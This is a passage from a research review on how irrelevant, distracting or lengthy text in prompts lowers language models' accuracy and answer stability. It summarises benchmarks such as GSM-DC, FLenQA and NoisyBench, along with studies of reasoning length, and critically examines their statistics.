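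To test this, the researchers used a separate model to score how similar in meaning each added text was to its question, and sorted the pairs into five groups by score. Accuracy fell as similarity rose, while the models' reasoning grew longer. But the analysis pooled all three kinds of text, and the groups with the highest similarity presumably contain mostly hard negatives, which differ from random documents in more than similarity.

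The passages were written from a prompt for text that would increase "plausible confusion", for example by echoing common pitfalls or nearly correct reasoning. Passages on the same subject written without that aim might do less harm. The GPQA Diamond passages are even described as "conflicting", which suggests that some were closer to false text than to irrelevant text.

The quality checks, which removed 2.7% of the examples, may not have caught such cases because their prompts describe the distractor as an incorrect answer option. For instance, if the correct answer is a date, the prompts require the distractor to be a date too. This makes sense for a multiple-choice option but not for a long document.

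Two further tests separate the effect of the kind of text from the effects of its length and position. In one, the researchers mixed types of distractor while keeping the total length constant. The mixtures did more damage than any single type, and those that included hard negatives did the most. Length alone therefore cannot explain the losses.

The other test placed the added text after the question instead of before it. Random chats did the most damage when they came last, probably because the model answered the last message in the chat instead of the actual question. This differs from getting distracted while solving the right problem, and the main experiments avoid it by placing all added text before the question.

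### Attention to distractors

In most language models, attention determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. The researchers measured how much attention Qwen3-4B-Thinking gave to distractors in simple arithmetic problems from *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. One problem mentions a cat and a dog, and the distractor is a 46% probability that the animals have certain weights. The model gave far more attention to the distractor when it answered incorrectly than when it answered correctly.

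This result fits the idea that the distractor misled the model, but it doesn't show that attention to the distractor caused the errors. A model that is already making mistakes may return to the distractor more often. It may also attend to the distractor to reject it, as the researchers acknowledge. A stronger test would be to reduce attention to the distractor and check whether the answers improve. The result also comes from one small model and easy problems, so it may not apply to unrelated text such as pseudo-words, which contain no numbers to misuse.

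### Distractors with a known structure

Mathematics problems offer more control, because a researcher can add a quantity and prove that the answer does not depend on it. *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025) describes an earlier benchmark, GSM-Plus, which adds on-topic sentences to problems that can be solved without them. These additions lowered accuracy even in larger and more advanced models. But handwritten sentences can differ in topic, numbers and wording all at once, so it is hard to tell what caused the drop.

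Yang and colleagues built their benchmark, GSM-DC, to control these differences. Each problem starts as a graph whose points are quantities and whose links show which quantities depend on others. Software picks the chain of quantities that leads to the answer, then adds others outside it. The added quantities may depend on those in the chain, but nothing in the chain depends on them, so the answer stays the same. The software then uses templates to turn the graph into sentences and shuffles the relevant and irrelevant ones together.

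In one example, each Arts Campus has three T&T Supermarkets. Each Science Park has one more Zion Market than an Arts Campus has T&T Supermarkets, and each Arts Campus has four times as many Meat Markets as a Science Park has Zion Markets. To find the number of Meat Markets, the model must calculate 3 + 1 = 4, then 4 × 4 = 16. The benchmark records the answer as 1 because it keeps only the remainder after dividing by 5.

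One distractor in this problem gives the number of supermarkets on a different campus. Another defines the number of Seafood Supermarkets as the sum of all three relevant quantities. This second distractor is worded just like the useful sentences and mentions the right places and shops. The only way to see that it is irrelevant is to work out which quantities the question depends on.

An automatic checker gives each solution three scores, each of them all or nothing:

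- Step accuracy requires every equation to be correct and to use only quantities that the solution has already defined.
- Path accuracy ignores the arithmetic, but requires every necessary dependency and no extraneous quantities.
- Answer accuracy checks only the final result.

Yang and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and Grok-3-Beta, on problems with two to five steps and one to fifteen distractors. Each prompt included five worked examples. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Each figure comes from 100 problems, so a score near 43% could be off by about 10 points either way, but both drops are too large to be due to chance.

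These figures do not measure the share of correct answers, which Yang and colleagues found stayed relatively high and was less sensitive to distractors. A solution can contain a faulty step and still reach the right result. The figures show the effect of going from one distractor to fifteen. The test had no version without distractors, so any harm from the first one is already in the starting score.

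The harm from distractors grew with the number of reasoning steps. Yang and colleagues describe the error rate as roughly proportional to m^δ, where m is the number of distractors and a larger δ means a steeper rise. For Grok-3-Beta, they report δ of about 0.11 for two-step problems and 0.49 for five-step ones. The second value does not fit the step scores above, so the exponents are less reliable than the general pattern. A δ of 0.49 would multiply the error rate by nearly four between one distractor and fifteen, but Grok's error rate rose from 57% to 81%, a factor of 1.4.

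### Searching for the most harmful text

The studies so far add text without checking first whether it will fool the model. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Focus*, instead search for text that does. A later version of the work is called *Adaptive Distraction*. The method takes a multiple-choice question and uses a second model to write additions to it:

1. The second model sees the question, the correct answer and one of the wrong answers. It adds context designed to steer the tested model towards that wrong answer, and repeats this for each of the others.
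2. A check rejects any version that changes the meaning of the question or makes it too long.
3. The tested model answers each remaining version several times. If it is never right, the search saves that version.
4. Otherwise, the search picks the most promising version and adds more context to it.

To decide which version to develop next, the search gives each one a value:

value = e^(2/r) / d

Here r is the share of correct answers and d is the number of rounds of additions so far. After the same number of rounds, a version that the model answers correctly a quarter of the time has about 55 times the value of one it answers correctly half the time, so the search concentrates on text that already lowers accuracy. A classifier also removes questions that seem too easy for added text to affect the answer, such as one asking for the world's highest mountain.

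Huang and colleagues applied the method to MMLU, CommonsenseQA, OpenbookQA and TruthfulQA. They tested twelve models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, and report that performance fell by about 45% on average. The additions were short, so large losses did not require a long prompt or meaningless text.

The search selects additions that made a model fail, so the 45% does not estimate how often ordinary irrelevant text causes an error. Some additions may have been kept by luck. A model that is right half the time will get three attempts in a row wrong one time in eight, so a search that tries many additions will find some that appear to make it fail. Huang and colleagues ran their final evaluation at a temperature close to zero, which makes the answers more stable but does not remove this selection effect.

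WTD measures how much randomly chosen text disturbs answers to the questions it affects most, while this search looks for text that is especially harmful to each question. A low WTD with pseudo-words therefore doesn't show that a model is robust to someone who can try many additions and keep the ones that work.

### Why the results do not form a single ranking

The similarity of added text to the question seems to explain lost accuracy better than it explains unstable answers. In the GSM-IC study by Shi and colleagues, on-topic sentences reduced accuracy more than off-topic ones, and in NoisyBench, hard negatives reduced it more on average than random text. Related text contains facts or numbers that a model can use by mistake, which mostly leads to wrong answers. But pseudo-words, which resemble no question, still changed individual answers substantially, both for better and for worse.

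INS and accuracy loss can rank the same two texts in opposite orders. Suppose one text corrects ten answers out of a hundred and spoils ten others, while a second spoils twelve and corrects none. The first has an INS of 20 points but doesn't change average accuracy. The second has an INS of 12 points and lowers accuracy by 12 points. Which text is worse depends on whether the aim is stable answers or high accuracy.

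Before any correction for noise, INS is always at least as large as the change in average accuracy. A large fall in accuracy therefore guarantees substantial instability, though instability can also be high when accuracy falls only slightly. When hard negatives lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's BBQ score by 33.5 points, its scores on individual questions must have changed by at least that much on average. Random documents lowered the same score by 4 points, so the average change per question could have been 4 points or much more. NoisyBench does not report the changes for individual questions that would show which.

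The closest comparison between the two studies is gpt-oss-120b on GPQA Diamond, which both tested. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, which used low reasoning effort, pseudo-words lowered the model's average accuracy by 2.1 points. NoisyBench used high effort and scored answers differently. In its tests, random documents lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, hard negatives by 5.0, and random chats (unrelated conversations) by 12.3, the largest of the four drops.

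## Does more irrelevant text do more harm?

Longer irrelevant text usually does more harm, though not in proportion to its length. A few meaningless words are enough to change some answers, and thousands more can change the answers to different questions. Position also matters, because filler between a question and the facts it depends on causes problems that filler does not cause when it comes before both and leaves them together.

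### From ten tokens to ten thousand

Zhang and colleagues repeated the MMLU-Pro test on gpt-5.4 and gpt-5.5 with 10, 100 and 1,000 tokens of pseudo-words instead of 10,000, to find out how much of the effect depended on length. Random letters take up many tokens, so ten tokens is only about 21 characters, or roughly three pseudo-words.

Even ten tokens of irrelevant text produced noticeable INS and WTD, and longer texts generally raised both scores. For gpt-5.4, WTD kept rising up to 10,000 tokens, where it reached 26.2 points, while for gpt-5.5 it levelled off after 100 tokens and was 10.0 points at 10,000.

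The ten-token result may have little to do with length. The pseudo-words come in a separate user message, so even the shortest version puts an unexplained extra message before the question. Zhang and colleagues do not report a test with a short but ordinary message, such as a greeting, which would show whether the gibberish matters or whether any extra message has the same effect.

A question that loses accuracy after three irrelevant pseudo-words may be unaffected by several thousand, and vice versa. The per-example changes after 10 tokens and after 100 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 for gpt-5.4 and 0.54 for gpt-5.5. Between 10 and 10,000 tokens, the correlation was only 0.08 for gpt-5.4 and 0.24 for gpt-5.5.

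The true overlap may be even smaller. As with the different types of text, the comparisons may use the same 20 responses without added text, which alone could produce a correlation of about 0.1 to 0.2 between the shortest and longest texts. The correlation of 0.08 for gpt-5.4 is therefore not evidence of real overlap, and the 0.24 for gpt-5.5 is weak evidence at best. The correlations between 10 and 100 tokens are probably somewhat too high for the same reason.

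### What a test at one length misses

A developer who tests gpt-5.4 with short texts will underestimate its worst losses at 10,000 tokens. For gpt-5.5, a test at 100 tokens would give about the right WTD for longer texts, but the questions that lose the most could be different. For example, if 50 questions lost an average of 10 points after 100 tokens and an entirely different 50 lost the same amount after 10,000, WTD would be the same at both lengths.

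This matters for chat histories, which grow with every turn. A model might answer one question correctly early in a conversation and incorrectly later, and do the reverse on another, so a sensible test would cover several context lengths that the product's users actually reach. The evidence comes from two OpenAI models, one benchmark and one type of text, and Zhang and colleagues did not test beyond 10,000 tokens.

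### An early test of length

Researchers had already found that length affects average accuracy. In FLenQA, the true-or-false test from *Same Task, More Tokens*, the model has to combine two facts. For example, one paragraph says that Julie Baker is younger than Julian Barton, another says that Samantha Arnold is younger than Julie Baker, and the model must decide whether Samantha Arnold is younger than Julian Barton. The researchers surrounded such paragraphs with filler to make prompts of about 250 to 3,000 tokens.

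The average accuracy of five models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, fell from 92% to 68% as the input grew to 3,000 tokens, far below the maximum the models accepted. Half of the statements are true, so guessing would score 50%.

Accuracy declined wherever the two relevant paragraphs were placed, but the drop was especially large when filler separated them. Most models did better when the paragraphs were next to each other, and often did best when both were at the end. Accuracy declined even when the added text was just more copies of these paragraphs, so that nothing was irrelevant and the models had nothing to search for. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better with these copies than with irrelevant text.

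In FLenQA, extracts from books usually did more harm than paragraphs from other questions in the dataset, which surprised the researchers. In GSM-IC and NoisyBench, text that resembled the question did more harm than text that didn't. FLenQA may differ because its researchers excluded any paragraph that mentioned the people or things in the question, so the paragraphs from other questions contained few facts that a model could use by mistake.

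Chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy in most cases but did not stop it from declining as prompts got longer. Its benefit grew with length only for GPT-4. With longer prompts, models copied fewer of the relevant facts into their reasoning, and most became more likely to answer before reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that newer reasoning models are also affected, producing shorter reasoning traces when the prompt contains a lot of irrelevant text.

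These models date from 2023 and early 2024. Their results are useful mainly for raising the question of whether models fail on long inputs because they cannot find the facts or for another reason.

### Can a model find the facts and still fail?

Du and colleagues designed their 2025 experiments to answer this. They made finding the facts as easy as possible, then checked whether accuracy still fell. Each prompt has the evidence at the beginning, filler in the middle and the question at the end. They used four tasks:

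- In variable sums, the evidence gives the values of 50 variables, and the question asks for the sum of three of them.
- In GSM8K, the evidence is a math problem with some worked steps, and the question asks for the result.
- In MMLU, the evidence is the text of a multiple-choice question, and the final part contains only the options and an instruction to choose one.
- In HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the evidence describes a function, and the final part tells the model to write it.

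To test retrieval, Du and colleagues asked the model to recite the evidence and the question word for word. Any difference from the original counted as a failure. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct recited 97.0% of the MMLU problems perfectly, both without filler and with filler extending the prompt to 30,000 tokens. But its accuracy on those problems fell from 63.2% without filler to 39.0% with it.

This is the clearest case because recitation did not get worse. Some of the other losses are harder to interpret. In the largest, Llama's accuracy on variable sums fell from 96% to 11%, but the share of problems it recited perfectly also fell, from 100% to 83%. Mistral-7B-Instruct's recitation rate on MMLU fell by 28.9 points at 30,000 tokens, close to its claimed limit of 32,000. The abstract reports losses of 13.9% to 85% "despite perfect retrieval", but the 85% comes from the variable sums, and the range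 omits Llama's smaller losses on GSM8K, which were between 5.4 and 12.3 points.

Perfect recitation also doesn't prove that the model found the evidence when it answered the question. Du and colleagues tested recitation separately, with a prompt that asked for it, and didn't ask for it when they measured accuracy. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Štorek, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a study of ten recent models, found a similar gap for computer code. The best models could repeat code almost perfectly from anywhere in a long prompt, but their understanding of what it did got much worse when the code was in the middle of the prompt.

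### Essays, spaces and masked text

The filler in that first experiment was essays by the investor Paul Graham, which might have distracted the models, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. Next, they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. Only the evidence and the question could then influence the answer, but they were still as far apart as before. In a further test, they put the spaces in front of the evidence, with the question directly after it.

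The table shows the change in accuracy with about 30,000 tokens of filler, in percentage points.

| Model and task | Accuracy without filler | Essays between | Spaces between | Masked filler between | Spaces before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, variable sums | 96.0% | −85.0 | −48.0 | −50.0 | −20.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 87.8% | −12.3 | −7.0 | −19.6 | −7.1 |
| Llama, MMLU | 63.2% | −24.2 | −20.2 | −21.1 | −19.4 |
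| Llama, HumanEval | 57.3% | −47.6 | −31.7 | −50.0 | −18.3 |
| Mistral, variable sums | 68.0% | −66.0 | −28.0 | −34.0 | −17.0 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 70.6% | −34.2 | −30.0 | −15.1 | −7.9 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 54.1% | −20.3 | −14.0 | −11.8 | −10.1 |
| Mistral, HumanEval | 34.8% | −34.8 | −11.0 | −7.9 | −9.8 |

Essays did more harm than spaces on every task, so the content of the filler matters. But accuracy also fell with spaces, and when the filler was masked so that the model could not attend to it. Masking leaves only the distance between the evidence and the question, so distance alone can lower accuracy. In the last column, the filler remains but no longer separates the evidence from the question, and accuracy still fell by 7.1 to 20.0 points.

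The added harm from distance between the evidence and the question depended on the task. On variable sums, Llama's score fell 48 points when spaces separated the evidence from the question, and 20 points when the spaces came before both. On MMLU, its score fell by almost the same amount in both arrangements.

Small differences in the table mean little, because Du and colleagues ran each experiment once. Mistral's GSM8K score without any filler ranged from 64.2% to 70.6% across the four experiments. Accuracy also did not always fall steadily. With spaces before the evidence, Mistral's accuracy on variable sums at 18,750 tokens was 3 points above its starting score, but at 30,000 tokens it was 17 points below.

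Mistral solved no HumanEval problems when the prompt included 30,000 tokens of essays. It may have stopped producing usable code, for example because it responded to the essays instead. Du and colleagues do not break down the errors, so it is unclear how much of the lost accuracy comes from faulty reasoning and how much from answers in the wrong form.

### Larger models lost less

Du and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and a Claude model, with spaces between the evidence and the question. These larger models were much steadier:

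- GPT-4o lost nothing on variable sums, 1.0 point on MMLU and 3.1 points on HumanEval at 30,000 tokens. Its largest loss at that length was 7.0 points, on GSM8K.
- Gemini 2.0 also lost nothing on variable sums. On GSM8K it improved, by 8.6 points at 15,000 tokens and 6.2 at 30,000. On HumanEval it lost 11.0 points at 7,500 tokens but only 1.8 at 30,000.
- Claude lost 6.0 points on GSM8K at 30,000 tokens and 67.6 points on MMLU.

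Claude's MMLU accuracy falls to 14.6%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Poor reasoning alone would not normally push a model so far below chance. More likely, Claude often gave no valid option, perhaps because it said that the question was missing.

The Claude results also appear to contain an error, because the rows for variable sums and HumanEval are identical. Both show a score of 90.2% without filler and changes of −0.6, −5.4 and −4.8 points. These figures fit HumanEval, where 148 correct answers out of 164 is 90.2% and the changes correspond to one, nine and eight fewer correct answers. All the other scores on variable sums are whole percentages. The variable-sums row is probably a copy of the HumanEval row, so Claude's real result on that task is unknown. The paper also names the model inconsistently, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the text and Claude 3.5 in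 the table.

All five models are now several generations old, and the two with the most consistent losses were small even by 2025 standards. The experiments show that length can lower accuracy without distracting content, but they are poor evidence of how large this effect is in current models.

### Why the position of the filler matters

Filler between the evidence and the question tests whether a model can retrieve earlier information and use it. In the MMLU task, the answer options come 30,000 tokens after the problem they belong to. A failure could mean that the model did not attend to the earlier text, could not use it from that distance, or confused it with the filler.

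In their experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the question intact and put it last, so a changed answer cannot be due to the model failing to find something.

The same model can therefore look robust in one test and fragile in the other. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose by 0.2 points when Zhang and colleagues put 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words before the questions. But when *General Decision Models* (2026) tested it on benchmarks where the evidence is somewhere in a long text, its accuracy fell as the text grew from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. GLM-5.3, another recent model, also became less accurate, and both models did worst when the evidence was near the middle. So recent models still have trouble finding information in long inputs.

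Du and colleagues came closest to Zhang and colleagues' design when they put spaces before both the evidence and the question. Llama's accuracy on MMLU fell by 12.1 points with 7,500 tokens of spaces, while pseudo-words changed the average accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' eight models on MMLU-Pro by between −3.6 and +2.3 points. Newer and larger models may be better at ignoring irrelevant text, but the benchmarks and the filler also differ. Du and colleagues report only averages, so their results do not show whether accuracy rose on some questions while falling on more.

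### Questions that need one fact or two

How much longer text harms answers also seems to depend on how much evidence the question requires. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (Dhara and Sheth, 2026) compared the benchmark SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a single passage, with HotpotQA, where the model must combine facts from more than one document.

For each of 200 questions per benchmark, the researchers kept a section of up to 256 tokens that contained the answer. They then added passages from other questions before it until the text reached 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, leaving out any passage that included the answer. The table shows how often each model gave exactly the expected answer.

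| Model | Benchmark | 256 tokens | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | SQuAD | 63.5% | 59.0% | 59.5% | 57.0% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | SQuAD | 54.5% | 54.5% | 55.5% | 52.0% |
| gpt-4.1 | HotpotQA | 57.5% | 40.5% | 33.0% | 30.5% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | HotpotQA | 50.5% | 32.0% | 26.0% | 26.0% |

On HotpotQA, gpt-4.1 lost 27.0 points, about four times the 6.5 points it lost on SQuAD. These figures come from the paper's own table, but the abstract understates the difference as "nearly twice". The smaller model lost 24.5 points on HotpotQA, slightly less than gpt-4.1, although the paper's text says it lost slightly more. Both models lost just under half of their starting scores on HotpotQA.

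The first added passages did most of the harm. Gpt-4.1 lost 17.0 of the 27.0 points with the first 256 tokens of added passages and only 2.5 with the last 1,024. *The First Drop of Ink* likewise reports a nonlinear effect when the share of misleading documents varies in a prompt of fixed length. Longer prompts in Dhara and Sheth's test also contained more separate passages, which can itself do harm. *More Documents, Same Length* (2025) reports that increasing the number of documents lowered performance by up to 20% even when the total length did not change.

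Dhara and Sheth offer a simple explanation based on attention. If a model spreads its attention evenly over a text of L tokens, a relevant section of s tokens gets a share of s/L. A question that needs k pieces of evidence requires the model to pick out the right text k times, so the chance of success should be proportional to:

(s/L)^k

The formula explains why accuracy should fall more on questions that need two facts, but the losses it predicts are much too large. Going from 256 to 2,048 tokens cuts the relevant share from 1 to 1/8, so accuracy should fall to 1/8 of its starting value when k is 1 and to 1/64 when k is 2. gpt-4.1 kept 90% of its starting accuracy on SQuAD and 53% on HotpotQA. Models clearly don't spread their attention evenly, and the formula can at most predict the direction of the effect.

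On HotpotQA, a single 256-token section may contain the answer but not the second document that the question depends on. The model then has to guess or rely on what it learned in training, even before any passages are added. Missing evidence could therefore explain part of the gap between the benchmarks. With only 200 questions per benchmark, the losses on SQuAD are also small enough to be partly chance, especially the 2.5-point loss for gpt-4.1-mini.

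Still, the average accuracy of gpt-4.1 on MMLU-Pro did not change after 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words, while here the model lost 27 points after fewer than 1,800 tokens of real passages. The likely harm is hard to predict from the number of irrelevant tokens without also knowing what the text and the task are.

### Unused evidence or a biased answer?

A model that answers a yes-or-no question wrongly may still have used the evidence, but started with a strong leaning towards "no". FLenQA showed signs of this, because some models answered "false" increasingly often as the input grew, although half of the statements were true.

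Sainath's *When Long Contexts Break Logic*, presented at ICLR 2026, tried to separate the two causes in small open models from three families (Qwen2.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-2). The tasks use rules of logic, such as modus tollens (if A implies B, and B is false, then A is false). Each prompt has a control with the same length and format but without the content of the evidence. How strongly the model favors one answer on the control shows its bias, and subtracting that bias leaves the effect of the evidence.

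Suppose a model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no" is −3 on the control prompt and −1 with the evidence. The model answers "no" both times, which is wrong if the evidence supports "yes". But the evidence moved the difference two points toward "yes", so the model did use it. A decision rule that corrects for the initial −3 would change the second answer to "yes".

Such corrections raised what Sainath calls oracle accuracy to between 83% and 93% on several rules of logic, so many apparent reasoning failures came from the final choice between "yes" and "no". However, the correction needed depended on whether the evidence was at the front, in the middle, at the end or mixed in with the other text, so a developer could not measure the bias once and apply the same correction to every long prompt.

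A change in how strongly a model favors one answer can also change its answers without lowering average accuracy, as with LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answered "yes" less often after irrelevant passages. Zhang and colleagues did not test for this, and their questions had many possible answers, so it is unclear how much of the instability they found could come from a similar bias.

### Reciting the evidence first

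If long inputs lower accuracy even when a model can find the evidence, one remedy is to shorten the input. Du and colleagues do this with two prompts:

1. The first prompt contains the full text and asks the model to copy out the relevant parts word for word.
2. The second prompt contains only the copied parts and the question, as if the user had started a new chat.

In one example, the model must say what type of film "500 Years Later" and "Manson" both are. It copies the two documents about these films from a long list, then receives only those two documents and answers that both films are documentaries.

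With essays as filler, recitation raised Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K at 26,250 tokens from 35.5% with the ordinary prompt to 66.7%. But it also raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% when there was no filler to remove, so some of the benefit may come from something other than the shorter input.

Du and colleagues also tried the method with GPT-4o on RULER, a benchmark for long inputs, using two sets of questions about documents. The gains were smaller, partly because GPT-4o already did well on the first set.

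| RULER task | Method | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA1 | Ordinary prompt | 90.4% | 87.8% | 88.2% |
| QA1 | Recitation first | 92.2% | 88.6% | 88.2% |
| QA2 | Ordinary prompt | 71.2% | 68.4% | 63.2% |
| QA2 | Recitation first | 73.2% | 72.4% | 65.4% |

Recitation improved scores at most lengths but hardly changed the overall decline as inputs grew longer. Between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, accuracy on QA2 fell by 8.0 points with the ordinary prompt and by 7.8 with recitation. The largest gain from recitation was 4.0 points, on QA2 at 32,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, where it should help most if it removed the harm from length, it gained 2.2 points on QA2 and nothing on QA1.

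A likely reason is that the model still has to read the whole text in the first step. If it copies the wrong document or leaves out a necessary one, the second step cannot recover the missing evidence. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on accurate retrieval and that it made the open models worse on RULER. The method also requires a second request to the model, and the first response can be long.

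Recitation helps less when the question is already complete, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, because the model has no evidence to copy. The equivalent remedy would be to send the question without the earlier text. Software can do that safely only if it can detect that the earlier text is irrelevant. This is often hard in a real conversation, where a question may depend on something the user said much earlier.

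## Does more reasoning before answering make answers steadier?

When software cannot remove irrelevant text from a prompt, a developer can give the model more test-time compute, the computation it uses while answering. Even brief reasoning makes answers much steadier when the irrelevant text is meaningless, but reasoning is less reliable against distractors. In several studies, longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy, sometimes on questions that models almost always answer correctly without reasoning.

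### Reasoning effort and pseudo-words

Zhang and colleagues repeated their MMLU-Pro test with the same pseudo-words at different reasoning effort settings. Raising gpt-5.4 from no reasoning to low effort sharply reduced both INS and WTD, and nearly closed the gap with gpt-5.5. At low effort, gpt-5.4 used only about 130 reasoning tokens per question, roughly the length of a short paragraph.

Raising effort further, from medium to high, did not reduce WTD for either model, and accuracy on some questions still fell a lot. However, WTD on this benchmark is based on only 50 questions, so its margin of error is wide and the test could have missed a modest improvement.

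At high reasoning effort, gpt-5.4 made almost no calculation errors, but it still sometimes answered the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule. Extra steps give a model a chance to redo a calculation. They probably help less when the model has misread the question, because later steps build on the misreading.

### Chain-of-thought prompting on four benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues also tested gpt-4.1, a model without a built-in reasoning stage. They asked for an answer and a brief explanation in the standard prompt, and for step-by-step thinking and an answer in the chain-of-thought prompt. The table shows each score with the standard prompt, then with chain of thought. Response lengths are for questions without pseudo-words.

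| Benchmark | Accuracy without pseudo-words | INS | WTD | Response length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 78.0% → 81.2% | 4.3 → 1.3 | 19.7 → 6.4 | 304 → 503 |
| GPQA Diamond | 57.3% → 64.1% | 5.6 → 2.3 | 22.7 → 3.7 | 589 → 884 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 3.8% → 4.6% | 1.0 → 0.8 | 5.4 → 4.8 | 1,178 → 1,473 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 30.4% → 32.2% | 3.1 → 1.7 | 11.8 → 7.6 | 111 → 207 |

Chain of thought cut both INS and WTD by more than two-thirds on MMLU-Pro, but it cut WTD by only about a third on SimpleQA Verified. The small change on Humanity's Last Exam is hard to interpret because of the floor effect.

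Reasoning may have helped less on SimpleQA Verified because the errors there were of a different kind. When Zhang and colleagues classified the errors that pseudo-words caused in gpt-5.4 without reasoning, 61.6% of those on MMLU-Pro were wrong calculations, while 96.0% of those on SimpleQA Verified were wrong facts. A model can redo a calculation as it reasons, but it usually cannot work out a fact such as who came second in a football group. This assumes that gpt-4.1 fails in similar ways to gpt-5.4.

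Whether a model reasons before or after giving its answer may matter as much as how much it writes. With the standard prompt, gpt-4.1 already wrote about 300 tokens per MMLU-Pro question, but that prompt makes it easy for a model to name an option first and justify it afterwards, as gpt-5.4 did with 22/2 + 9. The chain-of-thought prompt makes the model more likely to do the working first. Zhang and colleagues changed order and length together, so their results cannot separate the two effects.

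### Steadier answers or easier questions?

Reasoning also raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro when the prompt contained no pseudo-words.

| Effort | gpt-5.4 accuracy | gpt-5.4 reasoning tokens | gpt-5.5 accuracy | gpt-5.5 reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 0 | 80.2% | 0 |
| Low | 87.9% | 129 | 89.2% | 130 |
| Medium | 88.8% | 301 | 89.6% | 277 |
| High | 89.5% | 486 | 90.1% | 522 |

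This complicates the result, because a model that has become more confident in its answers will look steadier even if the added text affects it as strongly as before. Suppose that pseudo-words multiply the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by 0.6 on every question. A question that the model gets right 50% of the time then falls to 37.5%, a loss of 12.5 percentage points, while one at 95% falls to about 92%, a loss of about 3 points. If reasoning lifts a question from 50% to 95%, the measured change shrinks by about three-quarters, even though the effect on the odds is the same.

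Zhang and colleagues express this relationship with an approximation for small shifts:

Δ ≈ η × s × (1 − s)

Here s is the chance of a correct answer without added text, and η is the shift in the log odds. The product s × (1 − s) is largest when s is 50%, so it serves as a measure of the model's uncertainty.

In the tests without reasoning, answers to uncertain questions did change more. The correlation between uncertainty and the squared change was 0.21, and noise in the data limited it to about 0.43 at most. The correlation was also 0.21 for changes in log-odds, a measure that removes most of the effect described above. Answers to uncertain questions therefore seem to be more fragile, and not only because of that effect. Reasoning may steady answers partly by leaving fewer questions uncertain.

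Higher average accuracy is unlikely to fully explain the steadier answers. Chain of thought raised gpt-4.1's accuracy on MMLU-Pro by only 3.2 points, while INS fell by 70%. Without reasoning, gpt-5.4 and gpt-5.5 had nearly the same accuracy, but their adjusted WTDs were 26.2 and 10.0.

But average accuracy does not show how many questions have uncertain answers. Suppose a model answers ten questions correctly 50% of the time each. If reasoning moved five of them to 100% and five to zero, average accuracy would stay the same, but none of the ten would still be uncertain. Comparing log-odds changes at each effort setting would be a better check.

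If reasoning makes answers steadier mainly by raising the model's confidence in them, it will help less on hard questions where that confidence stays low even after long reasoning.

### Simple questions with distractors

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* provides the most direct evidence that more reasoning can do harm. The researchers wrote questions such as "You have an apple and an orange. Calculate how many fruits you have", and inserted one to five distractors between the two sentences. The answer is always 2. In one set of 2,500 questions, the distractors were statements with numbers, such as probabilities. In another, they were Python snippets that suggested other ways of counting.

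The researchers varied the length of the reasoning in two ways:

- They requested a certain amount. Claude and the open models received a keyword such as "think harder" and a maximum number of reasoning tokens, while OpenAI's models ran at low, medium or high effort. For Claude and the open models, they also tested the model with no reasoning.
- They let the model decide. It answered each question five times, and the researchers ranked the five responses from shortest to longest reasoning. They then compared the accuracy of all the shortest responses with that of all the second shortest, and so on.

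They tested nine models and reported three in detail. The table shows what happened to accuracy as reasoning grew longer.

| Model | Number distractors, requested length | Number distractors, model's own length | Code distractors, requested length | Code distractors, model's own length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% | Fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% | Fell from nearly 100% to about 80% | Fell, but by less |
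| o3 | Stable | Fell slightly | Rose | Rose with one distractor, no clear trend with more |
| DeepSeek R1 | No comparable fall | Fell from 70% to 30% with five distractors | No significant change | No significant change |

The results for o3 on the number distractors may look better partly because it reasoned more briefly than the other two models.

The reasoning traces suggest how a model can get such an easy question wrong. Typically, the model considered the distractor first, then the simple answer, then returned to the distractor. It also tried to use every piece of information in the prompt. This is sensible when a problem contains only what is needed, but here it led the model to base its answer partly on the distractor.

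Models were sometimes misled by a question's resemblance to a well-known problem. One question states that in a room of n people there is a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1, but the models often recognized the birthday paradox and tried to solve that instead. In tests that requested specific reasoning lengths, o3 did better on such questions when they contained more distractors, apparently because the extra text made the paradox harder to recognize.

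### Harder tasks with misleading details

In a more realistic task, models predicted students' grades from details such as study hours, sleep and stress. Study hours correlated most strongly with grades (0.73). Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on study hours, but as it reasoned longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Results for the other models were mixed. When the prompt included other students with their grades, every model's error fell, and Opus 4 kept relying mainly on study hours.

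The last task was 200 logic puzzles, in which a model fills in a grid from written clues. When the three models chose their own reasoning length, they all became less accurate as they reasoned for longer. In their shortest responses, the models tended to work through the clues systematically, while in their longest they often tested one possibility after another and questioned deductions they had already made.

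When asked to reason for specific lengths, o3 benefited from more reasoning only on the largest puzzles, which were also the only ones without distracting clues. The distracting clues may have cancelled the benefit on the smaller puzzles, or extra reasoning may have helped on the largest puzzles because they require the most deductions.

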